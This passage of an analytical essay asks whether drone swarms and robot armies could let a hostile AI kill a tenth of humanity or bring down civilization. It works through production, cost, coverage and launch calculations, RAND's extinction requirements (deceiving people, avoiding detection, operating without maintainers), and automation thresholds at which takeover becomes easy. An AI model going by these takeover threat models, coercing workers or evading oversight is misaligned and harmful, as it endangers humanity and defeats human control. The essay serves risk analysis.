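Since then, governments have produced millions of small armed drones, but they built them to fight soldiers, and people still fly most of them. Scharre's first doubt has therefore held up only in part. Defences exist, as he said, but they seem much less effective against small drones than large ones. He has been right about armed groups so far, since none is known to have come close to a WMD-scale drone attack.

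If a hostile AI gained command of a state's arsenal, terrorists' poor organization would be irrelevant, but it would matter a great deal whether the state had built millions of suitable drones. Russell told Breaking Defense (2019) that the obstacle was mass production rather than making a working prototype. He wanted a treaty to stop countries and companies from producing swarms openly, with inspectors who could look for hidden factories, much as inspectors do for chemical weapons.

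As a compromise, Russell has also discussed banning only small antipersonnel weapons. He cites the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding projectiles but left larger ones legal. Such a ban would let the great powers keep developing autonomous tanks and submarines. Russell considers it better than nothing, but warns that manufacturers would keep pushing against the size limit and that a black market would probably emerge. The ban would do little against an AI that already ran a country's factories, though it could leave fewer finished weapons for a hostile AI to seize.

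### Is new technology necessary?

Choussat (2026) revived the argument in a July essay, *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*. Choussat argues that most of the technology already exists and that killing civilians at random requires much less sophisticated targeting than destroying a protected military vehicle. Armies that make their drones more autonomous to resist jamming could therefore create a WMD without planning to.

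Some readers objected that a state willing to kill civilians indiscriminately already has cheaper ways to do it, including ordinary bombs. Others doubted that an armed group could find enough good engineers, test the weapons and keep the project secret. One thought weak states would build such drones mainly to threaten retaliation, as they might with nuclear weapons, because drones have been better at keeping enemies out of an area than at conquering one. The author replied that mass production would make the drones cheap enough to smuggle, and that nuclear weapons have stayed rare partly because the materials are hard to get.

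Deterrence offers little protection against an AI that doesn't mind retaliation. The objection that cheaper methods exist is stronger. An AI that only wanted to kill as many people as possible would have to weigh drones against its other options, and in *AI 2027* the AI chooses a biological weapon.

### Turchin's model

In 2018 Turchin estimated how many drones it would take to kill everyone. His deliberately crude starting model assumes that all the drones are already in the right place, no one defends against them, and each one destroys itself and kills one person without missing. He rounded the world's population up to 10 billion, so the attack would take 10 billion drones. The cheapest small drones with cameras cost about $30 at the time, which puts the total cost at $300 billion or more.

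Turchin thought that was too much even for a superpower, which he didn't expect to spend more than $100 billion on one weapon. To stay within that limit, drones would have to cost no more than $10 each. Protected shelters added little to his total. If it took hundreds of drones to kill each person in a well-defended place, and there were millions of such people, the attacker would need about another billion drones.

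He then turned the usual objections into five conditions that would all have to hold before drones became a global catastrophic risk:

- Drones cost less than $10 each, and perhaps less than $1.
- Superintelligence arrives at least several years after small, cheap computers can steer a drone as well as a self-driving car steers itself.
- Drones can travel more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly with the help of larger delivery drones.
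- They can get through defences.
- Somebody builds enormous numbers of them, and a war, a cyberattack or a mistaken order turns them on civilians.

Turchin judged the chance of extinction by drone swarms to be about 1 percent, without a calculation to support the figure. He thought drones were much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe that also had other causes.

Some of these assumptions have proved more accurate than others. Turchin expected suitable onboard computers to take at least another five to ten years, and the Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in 2026 carried computers that could apparently pick out a target. But each computer cost a few hundred dollars, so a complete weapon for $10 still seems far off. At roughly $500 each, the price of a typical FPV drone, 10 billion drones would cost $5 trillion. Turchin also expected a boom in consumer sales to bring prices down,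 but it was much smaller than forecast.

His spending limit now looks too low. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, and a country fighting for survival, or one whose economy an AI controlled, might spend far more than $100 billion on drones. The condition about superintelligence matters less here. Turchin included it because a superintelligence might arrive before anyone had built a large enough swarm, but a hostile AI could build the swarm itself.

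### A simple calculation

The assumption of one drone per death has aged worst, since Ukraine's figures suggest 4 to 40. Four drones per death is the same as 0.25 deaths per launched drone. The number of drones an attacker needs is the number of deaths divided by the deaths per launched drone:

800 million ÷ 0.25 = 3.2 billion drones

At $500 each, 3.2 billion drones would cost $1.6 trillion. Making them at a rate of 10 million a year would take 320 years. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that President Vladimir Putin said Russia had made 1.5 million drones in a year. At that rate, it would take more than 2,000 years.

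The result is very different if production grows. If factories make 10 million drones in the first year and double their output every year, they will have made 10 million × (2ⁿ − 1) after *n* years. The total passes 3.2 billion after a little over eight years, and about half of the drones come from the final year.

Smaller numbers of drones could also kill many people. The 10 million that Ukraine expects to make in 2026 would kill 2.5 million people at one death for every four drones, or 250,000 at one for every 40. Both figures assume that someone could arm all 10 million, bring them within range of people and launch them.

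The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Drones needed | Cost | Years without growth | Years with growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 billion | $1.6 trillion | 320 | 8.3 |
| 1 death per drone (Turchin) | 800 million | $400 billion | 80 | 6.3 |
| 0.8 deaths per drone (Russell's 80 percent) | 1 billion | $500 billion | 100 | 6.7 |
| 40 drones per death | 32 billion | $16 trillion | 3,200 | 11.6 |
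| 300 drones per death | 240 billion | $120 trillion | 24,000 | 14.6 |
| $100 per drone | 3.2 billion | $320 billion | 320 | 8.3 |
| 100 million drones in the first year | 3.2 billion | $1.6 trillion | 32 | 5.0 |
| Output doubles every two years | 3.2 billion | $1.6 trillion | 320 | 14.1 |

The figure of 300 drones per death is the very rough estimate for civilians in Kherson. Russell's 80 percent is generous as a measure of deaths per drone, because he was describing how often a weapon works, and a working weapon doesn't always kill. His remedy for failures, sending three drones after each person, would raise the chance of success from 80 to 99 percent but lower the deaths per drone from 0.8 to 0.33.

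If output doesn't grow, a tenfold mistake about the deaths per drone or the starting output makes the timeline ten times too long or too short, but if output doubles every year, the same mistake shifts it by only about 3.3 years. Changing the doubling time from one year to two then matters more, because it adds almost six years. The price doesn't affect the timeline unless the attacker runs out of money.

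So the result depends most on whether output can keep doubling, which is also the most doubtful input. In the eighth year, factories would have to make 1.28 billion drones at a cost of $640 billion, about a quarter of the world's military spending in 2024. Making them would take roughly 13 percent of the batteries and 18 percent of the cameras the world makes today, which is not obviously impossible. Explosives look harder to supply, because the attacker would need more than 160 times as many warheads as Russia reportedly planned to make for its drones in 2026.

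Suppose instead that output kept doubling until it reached 160 million a year in the fifth year, then stopped growing. That rate is within the range that Denain and Rivière forecast for world production by the end of 2030. The attacker would then need about 23 years to build enough drones, and most of them would sit in storage for years while their batteries deteriorated.

### The coverage problem

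The formula assumes every drone is already close to a living person. Small drones can't fly far, so an attacker would have to distribute them across the places where people live. A larger stockpile doesn't solve this coverage problem.

A sceptical reader of the Future of Life Institute's essay pointed out that drones costing about $100 had a range of only about 100 metres in 2020. Consumer models that could fly 1 to 8 kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. A drone that could cross a city would therefore have cost more than the institute's cheapest one.

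A drone with a range of 10 kilometres can reach an area of about 314 square kilometres from its launch site. The world has roughly 135 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica, so covering all of it would take about 430,000 launch sites, even if the circles around them could fit together without overlapping. Each site would need working drones and people or machines to launch them.

About half of humanity lives on roughly 1 percent of the land, so an attack that killed a tenth of humanity wouldn't have to reach every village. Coverage is a much greater obstacle to extinction, because each launch site can reach fewer people where they are thinly spread, and the last survivors might be on islands or in mountains thousands of kilometres from any drone.

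Turchin thought small fuel engines might eventually give cheap drones a range of about 1,000 kilometres. Solar-recharged drones might travel 10 kilometres a day, but they would take years to cross a continent and couldn't cross an ocean. Large craft could carry small drones, though he expected the carriers to cost even more than the drones they delivered. The institute's essay doubled the price of each drone to allow for delivery, which would raise the cost of killing 800 million people from $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion. If Turchin is right about the cost of carriers, the total would be higher still.

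An attacker would also need time to launch the drones. Launching 3.2 billion within a year would take about 8.8 million launches a day, more than 1,300 times Ukraine's average daily drone use in 2025. Spreading the attack over ten years would still take 880,000 launches a day, and survivors would have ten years to respond.

### Shelter, defence and other omissions

The same sceptical reader argued that most people are inside a building or vehicle at any given time, that the noise of the first attacks and phone messages would warn the rest to take cover, and that small drones would soon run out of power. The reader expected a single attack to be over within minutes. The essay's author called this analysis "highly speculative" and said it assumed that weapons would hardly improve and that governments would be willing and able to protect every vulnerable place. Turchin doubted that shelter would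 help for long, arguing that people can't survive in their basements for more than a few days.

Both are probably right, but about different weapons. Shelter works well against a drone that must attack within half an hour, and much less well against one that can wait or against fresh drones arriving every day. Sending fresh drones every day requires the continuing supply that makes a long campaign so difficult.

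For this reason, deaths per drone would probably fall as the campaign went on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker killed the first 100 million people at 0.5 deaths per drone, because they were crowded together and unprepared, and the next 700 million at 0.05. The first group would take 200 million drones and the second 14 billion. The overall average would be about 0.06 deaths per drone, even though the attack began at twice the rate the main calculation assumes.

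The Ukrainian estimate already reflects jamming, gunfire and other defences at the front. If additional defences stopped three-quarters of the drones that now get through, the attacker would need four times as many, or 12.8 billion. Weaver thought defending civilians would be harder than defending soldiers, because cities need cheap systems that police can use openly and that are unlikely to maim or kill bystanders when they miss.

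Reusable drones would lower the number. Turchin imagined larger drones that could each kill 10 to 100 unprotected people, but he had no measurements to support this. He also expected them to be more expensive and easier to shoot down. At ten deaths each, killing 800 million people would take 80 million drones. If each cost $20,000, the total would match the $1.6 trillion for small drones. The attacker would also have to supply repairs, energy and ammunition instead of replacing whole drones.

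The formula also counts only the people drones kill directly. Wars kill many others through hunger, disease and the loss of medical care. If every direct death led to three indirect ones, an attacker would need 800 million drones instead of 3.2 billion, and with yearly doubling could build them about two years sooner.

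## Could drones and robots bring down civilization?

The drones and robots that exist in late 2026 almost certainly couldn't bring down civilization by themselves, because people still build, launch and repair nearly all of them. If robots did most of that work, a hostile AI that controlled them might not need to fight a long war, because it could shut the robots down and leave the people who depended on them short of food, power and medicine.

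Evidence that a large attack is possible doesn't show that civilization would collapse, and a collapse wouldn't have to end in extinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that people live in many places and can adapt after a disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why nobody would stop the attack in time and why the survivors couldn't recover.

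### RAND's extinction study

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove its own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's paper on hijacked robots, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. A collapse of society that left survivors didn't count.

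The RAND team examined nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team still couldn't rule out extinction by an engineered pandemic, though an AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Very potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat", but the report adds that it is unclear how AI would help cause it.

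The team found that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer says an AI would fail if it lacked any one of these. He calls each scenario "immensely challenging" and says none could happen by accident. But he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, though that would take a big advance. According to Axios, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

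RAND didn't study drones as the main weapon, so its requirements apply to them only by extension. A drone campaign would make two of those requirements harder to meet. An AI could keep a pandemic secret until it began, and the disease would then spread without further help. But the first drone attack would reveal the campaign while nearly all the killing was still to come. The AI would also need maintainers from the first week, since it would have to keep replacing the drones it used.

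Harm on a civilizational scale is easier to cause than extinction, and a hostile AI could cause it without aiming for extinction. If it killed a tenth of humanity, more than 7 billion people would still be alive. Some of them could keep its power stations running, but only if they were willing, or were frightened or deceived into doing it.

### An AI with unlimited time

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that raises awareness of extinction risks, replied that RAND had applied the wrong test. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The organization argued that an AI could likewise take control without killing most people, and could then take as long as it liked to cause extinction by any method.

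Conquest is often harder than it was in the Netherlands, where German troops were already in the country when the bombs fell. German troops never reached Britain. German bombing killed about 43,000 civilians there in 1940 and 1941, roughly one in every 1,100 people, but the government fought on. Ukraine has also kept fighting for more than four years.

The reply is more convincing about whether the AI would have enough time. An AI that already ruled would have less need to hide, and it could avoid hurting anyone until robots had replaced its human workers. It would still need robots that could do maintenance, but it would have years to build them. The argument does not cover how the AI would gain control, which is when people could most easily stop it.

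Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill large fractions of humanity but is unlikely to cause extinction. The author calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. Sienicki and Sienicki treat a permanent loss of human control as a separate kind of catastrophe, which could happen even if people remained alive and prosperous.

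### Could swarms kill a million people?

Researchers who study global catastrophic risks often use a lower threshold than a tenth of humanity. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) set the threshold at a million deaths within several years, across several regions. They still thought swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to reach it in the near future.

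Maas and colleagues concluded that drone swarms looked less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. They started from the physicist Anthony Aguirre's estimate that killing 100,000 people with small drones would cost $40 million. An American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million, and a single nuclear weapon can kill hundreds of thousands of people. The war in Ukraine has made the comparison worse for drones. At four $500 drones per death, killing 100,000 people would cost $200 million.

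Their argument about supply is weaker now than when they made it. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 military attack drones in the following decade, and noted that consumers bought around 5 million civilian drones in 2020. Ukraine alone expects to make about 10 million drones in 2026. At four drones per death, killing a million people would take 4 million drones, or about five months of Ukraine's output. At 40 per death, it would take four years of that output. Production is no longer much of an obstacle to killing a million people, but it is still a large obstacle to killing 800 million.

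Delivery is still a problem, which Maas and colleagues mention but don't examine. They also doubt that a terrorist group could prepare such a large attack undetected, and no group has done so since their paper was published.

The remaining barrier is that governments have little reason to build swarms for mass killing. The states most able to build them already have more destructive weapons, so Maas and colleagues expected swarms to supplement those weapons rather than replace them. The war in Ukraine has weakened this barrier too by giving armies a different reason to buy small drones by the million.

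Maas and colleagues considered several ways their conclusion could be wrong. Each drone could carry enough weapons to kill many people, but then the ammunition supply would become the bottleneck. A state preparing for war with an equally powerful state might also expand production enormously. In 2020 the US Navy was already discussing how to deal with attacks by up to a million drones.

They also list repression and genocide within a country as cases that need more research. These may be the closest precedents for a hostile AI that has already taken control, because a government that kills its own people doesn't have to fight its way to them. In Rwanda in 1994, extremists killed at least 500,000 people in about 100 days, mostly with simple weapons. They controlled the roads and the local administration, and a great many ordinary people took part. A hostile AI could use armed robots instead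 of human participants, some of whom might refuse.

Even very large attacks would have to happen many times to reach civilizational scale. Maas and colleagues mention a debate about whether small states could use swarms to kill as many as 100,000 people at once. Killing 800 million people would take 8,000 attacks of that size, which is almost 22 years of daily attacks.

### Killing people directly

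Killing a tenth of humanity would take about 3.2 billion drones, even at the most favourable kill rate from the war in Ukraine. The attack would have to last months or years, and the AI would need working factories, transport, launch sites, communications and computers throughout.

A one-year campaign would involve almost 9 million drone launches a day. If one worker could prepare and launch 50 drones a day, which is an invented figure, the AI would need about 176,000 workers just to launch them. That is several times the number of humanoid robots in the world, and it doesn't include the workers needed to make the drones and transport them to the launch sites.

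People would probably maintain a hostile AI's weapons for months only if they thought they were fighting someone else. A world war could make them think so. Hostile AIs that ran the command software of several armies could try to prolong the fighting while soldiers on every side looked after the weapons.

Even the Second World War, the deadliest war in history, fell well short of this scale. It killed 70 to 85 million people in six years, a little over 3 percent of the world's population, and tens of millions of soldiers and workers kept its weapons supplied. An AI would have to cause a war about three times as deadly relative to population and prevent governments from making peace. If the war turned nuclear, drones would probably no longer be the main cause of death.

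### Causing a collapse

An attacker with far fewer machines might still stop most states and economies from functioning by killing leaders, damaging infrastructure and undermining public order. Most of the deaths would then come from hunger, disease and the loss of medical care.

Maas and colleagues thought attacks on vulnerable points in the world's infrastructure could cause a regional or even global disaster. They noted that such attacks don't seem to require autonomous weapons, and they weren't sure the deaths would exceed a million.

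Killing a country's leaders would rarely be enough to make it collapse. Governments have lines of succession, and officials can keep paying pensions and running water systems while politicians argue over who is in charge. The AI would also have to disable the leadership of about 100 of the world's nearly 200 states before the others took precautions. A surprise attack would give it the best chance, but the effects would have to last long after the surprise was over.

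Damage to infrastructure lasts only if it outpaces repair. Suppose, as a made-up example, that attacks disable 5 percent of a country's working equipment each day and crews restore 10 percent of the broken equipment. The share of equipment working would level off where daily losses equal repairs, at 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05), or about 67 percent. If crews could restore only 1 percent a day, it would level off at about 17 percent. Once the attacks stopped, crews working at the faster rate would fix about half of the remaining damage every week.

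An AI would therefore have to keep attacking for months or prevent repairs. Russia has attacked Ukraine's energy system for years, and the Ukrainian state still functions. Ukraine's own crews do the repairs, but they get equipment and money from countries that aren't under attack. A worldwide attack would remove much of that help, so other countries might be less resilient than Ukraine's experience suggests.

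Public order is harder to predict. Smith and colleagues found that participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, but had no detailed list of what to protect or disconnect first. They expected their emergency measures to have serious side effects, but didn't know how serious. In two of the four runs, they discussed how the public would react and whether people might panic. If governments disconnected transport, power and communications to stop hijacked machines, they could cause part of the collapse themselves.

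People often help one another after disasters, and local officials can restore some order without a national government. But most of the evidence comes from disasters in which outside help eventually arrived. There is no modern example of most states failing at once, so nobody knows how long cooperation would last.

A collapse would also threaten the AI. In a discussion with Lee, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running. An AI that shut down the world's electricity and trade would lose its own power and spare parts unless it had protected supplies. It could leave one region intact and keep its computers and workers there, but surviving armies would notice which region still had electricity. Lee's objection to full automation, that modern economies need people in a great many places, also applies here. His example was someone at a particular mine in Chile.

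An AI that didn't care about its own survival could ignore this problem, but it would have to do lasting damage very quickly, because it couldn't keep directing a campaign once its computers failed.

Survivors of a collapse would remain in danger even if the AI had stopped working. RAND, quoted in The Sociable, warns that a much smaller population would be less able to withstand the next natural catastrophe. A collapse could therefore lead to extinction much later, without the AI hunting down the last survivors.

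### Why not use another weapon?

An AI that wanted to kill most of humanity, and was capable enough to choose freely among weapons, probably wouldn't choose drones. It would have to keep replacing them, whereas a disease can spread without new supplies. RAND's team didn't include drones among its three main threats, and in *AI 2027* drones kill only the survivors of a biological attack.

Other weapons have long looked cheaper, too. Maas and colleagues cite a 1969 United Nations study that estimated the cost of causing the same level of civilian casualties at $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, and far less with biological weapons. They think these figures are probably outdated, but they conclude that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons has a much higher potential for global catastrophe than autonomous swarms do.

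However, an AI may not be able to choose its weapon freely. An AI installed in an army's command software might control thousands of drones but have no access to nuclear weapons or a laboratory. It might then use the drones even though other weapons would be more effective.

Unlike a disease, machines could also guard a data center, repair a power line, or threaten people while sparing the workers the AI needed. RAND's pandemic scenario includes such a role for machines or human helpers, because the AI would have to survive the loss of the people who maintain it and then reach isolated communities.

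Holding territory would take a large force, but perhaps not an impossible one. Military planners often use a rule of thumb of 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants of an occupied area. If each robot were as useful as a soldier, guarding all 8 billion people would take 160 million robots, while an AI that needed 30 million workers could guard them with 600,000. It would need more to guard the workers' families, and it would have to bring the workers together or spread its guards across many countries.

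The objection that a hostile AI would have better weapons than drones is therefore a strong reason to doubt that drones would be the main cause of death, but a much weaker reason to doubt that robots would serve as guards and workers. An AI that killed most people by any method would soon need machines to do the work those people had done.

### Today's world and a robotic one

Writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes how far automation would have to go. Today, if nobody could work in farming or any other major sector, that sector's output would fall to zero because the machines would stand idle. A sector reaches what Cotra calls "adequacy" when machines can produce at least something without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left.

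She expects that by the time AI reaches supremacy in producing AI, including the chips, factories and power stations it requires, every country will rely on a fully automated military. She thinks it would then be "trivial" for AI systems to take over. This seems right if the AIs cooperate, but less certain if some remain loyal to people and control armies of their own.

A hostile AI might not have to wait for industrial supremacy. If it had defeated humanity, adequate output in every industry it depended on could be enough to keep it running, however inefficiently.

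The number of people an AI needs to keep it running could fall a long way before it reaches zero. Cotra argues that once an AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, coerced workers or willing helpers could be enough. Lee doubts the number would fall that far before robots could do everything, because so many jobs require someone to be physically present. But he thinks an AI could direct a society of human workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before full automation. An AI with a robotic army might therefore be able to force people to maintain it long before it had robotic mines and factories.

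| | Today's machines | Largely robotic armies and industry |
|---|---|---|
| Direct killing | Soldiers, drivers and factory workers would have to keep supplying the attack for months | Robots could make, move and launch the drones |
| Collapse | Repair crews would work against the AI, which would also lose power and parts | The AI could stop essential work while maintaining its own facilities |
| After the attack | The AI would probably need tens of millions of people | The AI would need few people or none |

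Two theoretical papers describe how this change could affect an AI's incentives. In the model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), an AI population that depends entirely on people to restore it after failures can't outlast them, while a sufficiently autonomous one can keep growing as humans decline. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) concludes that an AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero as its dependence on them ends. After that, laws could protect people only if another AI enforced them or the AI's own design made it obey. These are mathematical results that follow from their assumptions, and they don't show how a real AI would behave. For example, the mutualism paper assumes an AI with insatiable goals and says this could be false.

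Some of the machines a hostile AI could use to bring down civilization already exist. David Dalrymple, an AI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), calls the world's machines and infrastructure technological "dry powder" because they are controlled by devices that are easy to reprogram. But few of today's robots could repair a power line or load a drone, even if an attacker reprogrammed them.

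Armies may automate before mines and power stations do, since they have more money and a stronger fear of falling behind. If so, there could be a period when an AI could win a war quickly but still need human workers afterward, which would give those workers some power to resist. That power would depend partly on decisions made in peacetime. For example, a country that kept trained staff and manual controls in its power stations could switch off hijacked robots without losing electricity.
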